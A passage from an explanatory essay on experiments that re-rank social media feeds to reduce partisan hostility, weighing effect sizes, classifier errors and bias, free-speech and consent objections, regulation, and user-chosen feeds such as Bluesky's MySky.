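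That correction is probably too severe for polarisation. The researchers designed four of the five rankings specifically to reduce it, so they were not just searching ten outcomes for a result. All five estimates also point in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the rankings share one control group. If people in that group became more hostile for some other reason, every ranking would appear to have helped. The registered plan also left the researchers some choice in how to combine the survey questions, which could matter for a result this close to the threshold.

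Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. People with new rankings were no more likely to stop answering surveys than the control group, so dropout is unlikely to have created the effect. But it made the sample less typical, since the people who stayed were willing to let researchers record their feeds for months in return for $10 and a chance to win $500.

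The sample also leaned left, with 62% of participants either Democrats or closer to the Democrats. This is less of a concern because polarisation fell by similar amounts among Democrats (0.026 SD) and Republicans (0.032 SD). It is less clear whether the result applies equally to all three platforms. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the rankings began, the fall was only 0.015 SD and could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, the fall was 0.027 SD.

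Jigsaw's funding is a reason for caution, especially as some of its staff are co-authors and a successful result is good publicity for its Perspective software. But the team registered its plan for the two Perspective rankings in advance, and one of them produced no clear reduction in polarisation. Add News, which did not use Perspective, did just as well as Downrank Toxic.

### How the effect compares with others

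The results of other experiments are similar in size, but they measure slightly different things.

| Change | Length | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Five new rankings on three platforms | Three to four months by the final survey | Party gap 1.5 degrees narrower |
| Moving AAPA posts down on X | One week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Subscribing to opposing news outlets on Facebook | Two months | Party gap 0.96 degrees narrower |
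| One-off treatments, such as correcting misperceptions | Usually one session | 5.4 points less animosity, mostly gone after a week |

Stray and colleagues see the first three as a sign that this line of research is producing repeatable results. However, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* measured only warmth towards the other party. If about half of the 1.5 degrees for the five rankings came from such warmth, the comparable figure is closer to 0.7 degrees.

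The fall of 0.027 SD is also about the same as the estimated effect of leaving Facebook for five weeks before the 2020 election (0.031 SD). The two experiments used different indexes, and both estimates are imprecise. But rearranging a feed might do as much as leaving Facebook, without making people give up what they value about the platform.

The much larger figure for one-off treatments comes from *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025), which combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 studies. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three quarters of the effect had disappeared after a week and nearly all of it after two. The average effect therefore fell from 5.4 to about 1.35 within a week, which is about the size of the ranking effect.

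Holliday and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effects. In an experiment with 3,500 people, they gave some participants several treatments at once. In another, with more than 5,000 people, they repeated a treatment later as a "booster shot". Neither approach produced substantially larger or longer-lasting reductions in animosity.

Stray and colleagues think the main advantage of changing a ranking over one-off treatments is that a platform can keep the ranking running indefinitely. They believe their experiment was long enough to measure a lasting effect, since users usually take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. But their estimate combines both follow-up surveys, and about 60% of the responses came from the one before the election. At the time of that survey, the three contest entries had run for about a month on X and Reddit, and for only a week or two on Facebook. The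 combined figure can't show whether the effect had grown, held steady or faded by January.

The team's online summary goes further, calling the effects of a new ranking permanent and potentially compounding. The final survey took place while the new rankings were still running, so nobody knows how long the effect would last without them. The failure of the booster shots also gives some reason to doubt that the effects of repeated exposure accumulate, though a few repeated treatments are very different from a feed that changes every day.

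### Whether a whole platform would see a larger effect

Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform gave everyone a new ranking. They offer three reasons, which they acknowledge their experiment could not test.

The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. About half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, yet the extension recorded an average of only 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms. The new rankings therefore affected a small part of what many people saw. But more exposure may not bring a proportionally larger effect. Even leaving Facebook, which removes its feed from every device, had only a very small effect on affective polarisation. A ranking that adds helpful posts might do more than removing the whole feed, but this would need separate evidence.

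Another reason is that people who become less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, which would make their friends less hostile too. This is plausible, since people wrote less toxic posts when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic text from them. However, the total effect could still be small. If each reduction in hostility caused a further reduction half as large among the people who read the posts, the total would be 0.027 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 0.054 SD. This is double the original effect, but it would still be hard to notice in any one person.

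Authors' incentives could matter more. If constructive posts reached more people, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write them, and everyone would see the results. Holliday and colleagues, including Lelkes, who helped judge the ranking contest, conclude that lasting progress probably requires changes to politicians' behaviour and to the incentives that fuel conflict. Stray and colleagues argue that changing a platform's algorithm is a structural change of this kind.

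Authors might instead learn to satisfy the classifier. Perspective scores posts higher for personal stories and reasoning, so a campaigner could put an attack on the other party inside a moving story about a relative. Users might also complain of bias once they knew that the platform was promoting posts by 95 approved news outlets, whereas participants in the experiment did not know which ranking they had. Authors who depend on outrage could move to a rival platform and take some of their readers with them. Any of these responses could make the effect on a whole platform smaller than in the experiment.

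The researchers have begun to put the idea into practice. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), Stray and Renée DiResta describe MySky, a Bluesky feed that scores posts for engagement and constructiveness and lets users set the weight of each. It had more than 60,000 daily users by September 2026. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that MySky's constructiveness score builds on the Perspective classifiers. But people choose to use MySky, so comparing them with other Bluesky users would not show how the feed affects them. Most people who post on Bluesky also still write mainly for readers who use other feeds.

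A platform could test authors' incentives directly by choosing authors at random and giving most of their followers the new ranking. If those authors then wrote less hostile posts than authors whose followers kept the old ranking, the case for a larger effect would be much stronger.

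## Whether these remedies suppress legitimate opinion, and who decides

The ranking experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand volunteers. A platform that adopted the same rankings for everyone would decide which political posts millions of people see, without the consent of the people who wrote them. Some of those people write abuse, but others make fair accusations in angry words or belong to movements with good reason to be angry.

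### When a warning looks like hostility

Suppose a governor closes half the polling stations in districts that vote for the other party. A resident posts that the governor's party is rigging the election, that the party's turnout figures are false, that nobody should trust its supporters, and that her own side should refuse to work with it. If the accusation is true, other voters need to read it. But in the X experiment that ranked AAPA posts lower, her post could have scored four out of eight, enough to move it down the feed.

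The instructions given to the language model in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* make such mistakes likely. One of the eight factors was biased evaluation of politicised facts, and the instructions added that such posts may "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance", as most political argument does. For social distance, the instructions mentioned terms that increase distrust or insecurity, which a warning about a rigged election can hardly avoid.

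These two factors and partisan animosity were the most common in participants' feeds, and they tended to appear alongside general distrust of people. A post could therefore score four without supporting violence, cheating or an undemocratic candidate. The extension then multiplied the post's position by its score and by ten, and moved it down that many places, so a post in third place with a score of four dropped 120 places.

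How many legitimate posts this pushes down depends on the classifier's *precision*, the share of flagged posts that deserve the flag. Of every 1,000 posts that participants viewed before the experiment changed their feeds, about 320 were political, and the classifier flagged 106 of those. If its precision was 80%, an assumed figure, about 85 of the flagged posts deserved the flag and about 21 did not. If the classifier also missed no hostile posts, about 235 of the political posts were legitimate, and the ranking would push down about one in eleven of them.

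| Assumed precision | Rightly flagged, per 1,000 posts | Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 posts | Wrongly flagged, per user per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 101 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 85 | 21 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 64 | 42 | 6.7 |

The last column uses the average of 158 posts a day that participants viewed.

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, the laboratory study that preceded the X experiment, provides some evidence on how well a language model makes these judgements. Two members of the research team rated political posts from Facebook, and the researchers compared these ratings with GPT-4's on 200 of the posts. On their measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

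| What GPT-4 and the experts rated | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 0.81 |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.73 |
| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | 0.51 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.32 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | −0.09 |
| Total score | 0.78 |

GPT-4 was good at recognising dislike of opponents and support for violence. It did no better than chance at recognising support for undemocratic practices, the judgement needed to tell someone who wants to rig an election from someone who accuses others of rigging it. Because the X experiment required a post to show four factors, one wrong judgement often made no difference. Today's language models would probably do better than GPT-4 or the cheaper GPT-3.5 that the X experiment used. But a better model would only follow the definitions more closely, including the one that covers taking a political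 stance.

A score can also measure something other than what its name suggests. Stray and colleagues planned to reward "nuance" in their six-month experiment but dropped that classifier because it mostly measured comment length. Crooked Timber's *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (2024) reports a critic's objection that "toxicity" has no agreed definition and that people sometimes use the word to avoid hard debates about democratic governance.

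The best reply to these objections is that every ranking hides some posts. Engagement-based ranking can put a calm warning about polling stations below an angry one, without the consent of whoever wrote it. A new ranking should therefore be judged by comparing the posts it would bury with those the present one already buries. On this view, the new ranking penalises the resident's manner rather than her message, since her post would probably have scored one or two and kept its place if she had listed the closed polling stations and asked people to complain.

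That is a good defence for people who have time to choose their words, but a poor one for someone whom officials have just turned away from a polling station. A platform could protect more of these posts by requiring at least one of the four factors to be support for violence or undemocratic practices. However, GPT-4 was worst at recognising support for undemocratic practices.

### Whether the mistakes fall on one side

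Before the X experiment changed any feeds, the classifier flagged 34.3% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 28.5% of those in Democrats' feeds. This could mean that Republicans saw more hostile posts, or that the classifier was more likely to flag conservative wording even when it was no more hostile. The figures also group posts by who saw them, not who wrote them, and some of the posts in Republicans' feeds came from Democrats.

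Other research does not establish what the rates should be. *F*** You Biden* (2026), a study of hostility between American partisans on X, cites an analysis of nine countries that found no consistent difference in toxicity between left-wing and right-wing posts. It also cites a study of Twitter in 2020 in which both parties' supporters were more toxic when replying to opponents than to allies, and the difference was larger among Democrats. A fair classifier might therefore flag one side more often in one country or year and less often in another.

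So testing a classifier for bias requires comparing how often it is wrong about each party's posts, whether or not it flags both parties at the same rate. Suppose it flags 53 posts from each party, and its precision is 90% for one party and 70% for the other. It wrongly pushes down about 5 posts from the first party and 16 from the second, a difference that would be hidden if only the overall precision of 80% were published. Checking for this difference requires people from both parties to judge a random sample of flagged posts without seeing who wrote them.

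A platform's owner could also bias a ranking on purpose by adding a sentence to the model's instructions, which outsiders never see. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave language models left-wing or right-wing personas and asked them to identify hate speech against political groups. With a left-wing persona, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged more posts whichever side they attacked. Two larger models more readily flagged attacks on their persona's own side. The X classifier had no persona, so these results are not evidence that it was biased.

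Dialect is another known source of error. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as other tweets. Those were older systems, and classifiers that detect particular attitudes instead of rudeness may avoid some of the problem. But a platform should test its classifier in each language and dialect before relying on it, because such errors can silence a group even if the ranking treats both parties equally.

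### Movements that divide people for good reason

A more basic objection is that polarisation may be the wrong thing to reduce. Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, argue that groups struggling for equality often cause polarisation because they threaten the status of those above them. The American civil rights movement and Black Lives Matter both provoked a strong backlash. Kreiss and McGregor count such movements as advances for democracy and write that "we cannot sacrifice equality and justice on the altar of social cohesion". They also point out that the less polarised past, which many researchers treat as a healthy baseline, included authoritarian white rule in the American South that both parties generally upheld.

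One of their examples shows that a rise in polarisation can be welcome. White Democrats and white Republicans have moved further apart in their attitudes to race, largely because the Democrats' attitudes towards Black Americans have become more favourable. An algorithm that minimised the polarisation–disagreement index would treat this change as harm. The conservation law in the network models implies that the algorithm could also lower the index by getting people to voice opinions further from their own. A movement's supporters might learn to keep quiet.

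Most of the feed experiments target affective polarisation, so they avoid part of this objection. But Kreiss and McGregor also ask whether it is bad for citizens to feel negatively about a party whose members act illiberally. A feeling thermometer measures how negative the feeling is, but not what the party has done to deserve it. Kreiss and McGregor also warn that measures against emotional content can hurt movements that rely on moral appeals. Downrank Toxic, one of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, penalised outrage regardless of its cause.

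Bridging also puts small minorities at a disadvantage. The Diverse Approval ranking chose posts that a language model predicted both an average Republican and an average Democrat would value. A demand that most people in both parties dislike would fail this test however politely its supporters put it, and many demands for equal rights were that unpopular at first.

Jonathan Stray, who led the six-month experiment, had already answered part of this argument with two co-authors in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, 2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that political groups often have goals that cannot be reconciled. In her view, democracy should allow this conflict but turn enemies into adversaries, who fight to win but accept their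 opponents' right to do the same. Theorists call conflict between adversaries *agonistic*. Someone who demands the repeal of an unjust law and blames the party that passed it is an adversary in this sense, while someone who calls the party's voters vermin is treating them as enemies.

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri argue that a platform should reward constructive conflict over destructive conflict, without judging whose cause is right. They note that all mass movements claim to be fighting for justice. They think platforms are not equipped to decide which of them are, and that nobody should give platforms that power. They call suppressing all conflict "authoritarian pacification", but say that supporting everyone would let the conflict escalate. The later experiment had the same aim, which Stray and colleagues describe as "not to eliminate conflict or enforce consensus".

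This answers the charge that they want everyone to agree, but it does not make the policy neutral. People who benefit from the way things are find it easier to discuss it politely. Applying the same rule on tone to everyone may therefore reduce a protest movement's readership more than its opponents'.

The alternative, a ranking that favours democratic movements, would need someone to decide every day which movements qualify. Kreiss and McGregor object to treating Black Lives Matter and Stop the Steal, the campaign to overturn the 2020 presidential election, as equally harmful, and they are right that the two are very different. But supporters of both said they were defending democracy, and many such claims would be much harder to judge. In a country with a repressive government, officials would put pressure on whoever made the decisions. It is safer for a platform to judge how people treat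 each other than what they want, provided it checks which groups lose readers as a result.

The experiments also tested only half of the agonistic aim. Stray and colleagues measured affective polarisation, empathy with the other party and support for political violence, all of which concern destructive conflict. To find out whether constructive conflict survived, researchers would need to measure how much people still signed petitions, joined protests and criticised those in power. People who left Facebook before the 2020 election signed fewer petitions, so a change that calms people can also make them less active.

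### Changing people's attitudes without asking

Even a ranking with a good aim may seem manipulative if people don't know that it is meant to change how they feel. Piccardi and colleagues defend their experiment by arguing that rearranging a feed adds no extra risk because platforms already control what people see. Their participants had also given informed consent, could leave at any time and received $20 for finishing. A platform's ordinary users would not have agreed to such a change. Companies already influence them without asking, but that does not justify doing more of it.

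A better version of the argument is that every feed affects attitudes. X's algorithm moved some users' opinions to the right, whether or not anyone at the company intended it. Even a chronological feed favours people who post often. A platform has to order posts somehow, so it will influence people even if it refuses to choose an aim.

Reducing hostility is still easier to defend than promoting one side's activists, because it leaves people free to keep their policy views and vote for the same party. Supporters of each party could also accept this aim for themselves, as long as the ranking works on both. A feed that made Republicans warmer towards Democrats, but not the reverse, would not meet that condition. The company should also announce the aim and let users refuse it, because an aim that would cause an outcry if people knew about it probably lacks their consent.

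Most participants in the X experiment said they noticed no effect on their experience. That made their survey answers easier to trust, but it would be troubling in a permanent policy, because people can't object to a change they can't detect.

A lack of complaints can be a misleading sign that a remedy respects free speech. In the laboratory study, Jia and colleagues showed each of 1,178 American partisans one of six versions of a feed made of real political posts. One version moved antidemocratic posts to the bottom. Another left them in place but blurred them behind a warning that readers could click through. People who saw the warnings rated the platform's threat to free speech 0.75 SD higher than people whose feed had moved the posts down. Yet a warning arguably interferes less, since readers can still open the post in its original place with one click. The most likely explanation is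 that people could see the warnings but couldn't tell which posts had been moved. A company that chose the remedy with the fewest complaints would therefore choose the least visible one.

The obvious next experiment is to tell some participants exactly which posts the ranking moves down, show them examples and let them turn the ranking off. If most kept it on and still became warmer towards the other party, the charge of manipulation would be much weaker.

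### How to measure suppression

A platform can test whether a change to its ranking suppresses opinion by comparing the reach of posts before and after the change, separately for each viewpoint and social group. The comparison works best with posts that make the same criticism of different targets. If posts accusing one party of corruption lose 30% of their views, and equally well-founded posts about the other party lose 10%, the ranking favours the first party. The platform also needs separate figures for small parties and minorities, because a ranking can treat the two largest parties alike and still greatly reduce the reach of everyone else.

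The published trials provide little evidence on whether a ranking reduces some authors' audiences more than others'. The figures from X show how often the classifier flagged posts in each party's feeds, but not how many readers each side's authors lost. Stray and colleagues planned to compare how rankings affect participants of different parties, races and genders, but this would not measure whether some authors lose more of their audience.

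People who think a platform is hiding their political posts may also stop writing them, a form of suppression that measures of reach would miss. In the X experiment, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how many posts and replies participants wrote. But the experiment changed participants' feeds without reducing the reach of their posts, so it did not test whether being ranked lower discourages people from posting.

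Stray and colleagues recorded 1.2 million posts and comments by their participants, but have left the analysis of their toxicity for a later paper. If toxicity fell, people may have made the same criticisms more politely or just talked less about politics. Counting civil political posts as well as toxic ones would help show which happened.

Appeals can reveal mistakes only if authors know that the platform has ranked their post lower. In the browser-extension experiments they did not know, so nobody could appeal. Even when authors can appeal, the results don't show how often the platform is wrong overall. Suppose a platform lowers 1,000 posts, 50 authors appeal and moderators side with 20 of them. Moderators have admitted a mistake in 40% of the appeals, but the error rate among the other 950 posts could be much higher or lower. The people who appeal may be those with the strongest cases,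 or just those with the most time. The platform would also need to review a random sample of the other posts and publish the error rate for each group.

### What governments can require

Platforms have the technical means to do all this, but they have little reason to publish results that embarrass them. They also profit from attention, and a new owner can quickly change the ranking. According to *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* (2025), a law review article, private governance and legal regulation are potential substitutes for achieving the same policy goals. But a government that misuses a law on ranking can reach every platform at once, whereas a company that misuses its ranking affects its own users. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, argues in *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* that too much regulation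 of feeds invites government control over the flow of information.

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what legislatures can order platforms to do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that restricted how platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards. The majority also reasoned that a state may not interfere with those choices just to get a balance of views it prefers. The Court left open whether the same protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave.

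A company that chose to rank hostile posts lower would therefore have strong protection, and a law that forced it to do so would probably be hard to defend in court. It is less clear how much protection a ranking based purely on engagement would have. *Machine Manipulation*, an article in the University of Colorado's law review, argues that editing by AI should get less protection than editing by people, because AI can manipulate behaviour and takes decisions away from people. But if courts accepted this argument, governments would also gain more power over rankings designed to reduce hostility, since those depend on AI too.

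The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* concludes that many proposals for regulating amplification face serious constitutional hurdles, but that a few with content-neutral goals, such as privacy or competition, may be possible. Officials would have to judge what posts say to enforce a law against promoting "partisan animosity", but not to enforce a law that gave users the right to a different feed.

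Content-neutral rules can also reduce dislike of the other party. In the laboratory study by Jia and colleagues, this dislike was 4.8 points lower on a 100-point scale among people with a chronological feed than among people with an engagement-ranked one. Moving antidemocratic posts down had almost the same effect (5.0 points) but required someone to judge every post. But Facebook users who switched to a chronological feed for three months showed no such improvement, so the laboratory result may not carry over to ordinary use.

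The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. These include harm to elections, public debate and freedom of expression. A platform that reduced hostility by burying criticism would reduce one of these risks but increase another. Platforms of this size must also offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

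The Act could help with appeals too. When a platform limits a post's visibility for breaking its rules, it must generally tell the author why and provide a way to complain. But a platform can also rank posts lower without deciding that they break any rule, and this duty may not cover those posts. Extending it to them would be difficult, because every post that is not ranked first could have been ranked higher. It would be more practical to require platforms to publish their ranking criteria and error rates.

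Enforcement has so far dealt more with transparency than with what rankings promote. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its archive of adverts and researchers' access to data. Without that data, outsiders can't measure whose posts lose readers. In January 2026 the Commission widened its investigation to cover the risks of X's recommendation system.

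Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri suggest something between a legal order and a company's private choice. They want the public to help write clear guidelines for platform design in places with serious conflict, along with measures of conflict that outsiders can use to hold companies to account. This would make the aim more legitimate, although the people who help write the guidelines may not be typical of those affected by them.

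### Letting users choose

If platforms and governments are both risky judges of what to rank lower, users could decide for themselves. Any single feed would disappoint many of them. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans surveyed preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

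Bluesky already allows this kind of choice. Anyone can build a feed, and users can pin several and swipe between them. When a user opens one, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to a program run by the feed's creator, which returns a ranked list of posts. Bluesky places no constraints on that list (Greenwood and Garg, 2026, *Paper Skygest*). Someone who dislikes one creator's definition of hostility can switch to another feed without leaving the network or losing contacts.

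Greenwood and Garg's own feed, Paper Skygest, shows posts that people the user follows have written about academic papers. It is also an example of how a feed's creators can ask for consent. On a user's first five visits, a notice explains that the creators are doing research and what data they collect. Users can have their data removed and keep using the feed. Greenwood and Garg added the notice several months after launch and then showed it to existing users as well.

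Whoever sets the default feed keeps most of the power, even on a network with thousands of alternatives, because most people do not look for a new one. On X, about three quarters of the participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues were using the default feed. Between March and September 2025, about 1,000 people used Paper Skygest on an average day, on a network with more than a million daily users. About half of those who got past the notices hardly came back after the first week. Paper Skygest is meant for academics, which limits its audience, and MySky, a feed that lets users set the weight given to constructive posts, has many more users.

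Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are trying to make such feeds easier to build. The challenge announced GreenEarth, a project to create free, open-source software for AI-driven recommendations. The software is meant to let users of Bluesky, and of other apps that use the same underlying system, choose from a range of feeds or create their own. Open code would also let critics see what a feed ranks lower and, if they disagree, copy the feed with a different definition.

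Letting users choose their feeds addresses concerns about consent well and concerns about suppression fairly well, because no single definition determines how many people an author reaches. It does less to reduce hostility. The people who choose a constructive feed may be those who least need one, while people who enjoy attacks on the other side can choose a feed full of them. The targets of any harassment that follows have no say in that choice.

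### Changing the words and not the reach

Some tools do not change how posts are ranked in the feed. One is a prompt that asks people to reconsider a draft when software detects offensive language in it. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico report a randomised experiment on Twitter in which people who received such prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than people who did not. Users could ignore the prompt and post the tweet unchanged, without losing any reach. If the software were biased, it would still annoy some groups with more prompts than others, but it would not hide their posts.

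AI can also suggest ways to reword a message. For *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun control and had them chat online. In some pairs, a language model offered one person politer or more understanding versions of a message before they sent it, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The suggestions improved the quality of the conversations and made people more willing to respect the other side's right to its views, but did not change their opinions on gun control. This is close to what the agonistic theorists want, since the two people still disagree but treat each other better.

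A chat between two strangers who have agreed to talk is much easier to improve than a public quarrel, where people often write to impress their own side. Evidence from public discussion is more mixed. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares political comments from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. AI use was associated with less hostility but more one-sided opinions. The researchers compared people's comments with their own earlier ones, which rules out some differences between people who use AI and people who don't. But people chose when to use it, so the AI may not have caused the whole change.

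A reader worried about opinion polarisation would count this as a failure, while Kreiss and McGregor might see nothing wrong with people arguing their case more strongly and insulting each other less. They would have more reason to worry about what a rewording leaves out. If the resident whose polling station was closed accepts a suggestion to change "they are stealing our votes" to "I have concerns about access to voting", her post will offend fewer people, but it will no longer make the accusation. Researchers could check for this by asking readers what each version accuses the governor of, and asking the people who wrote the posts whether the new wording still says what they meant.
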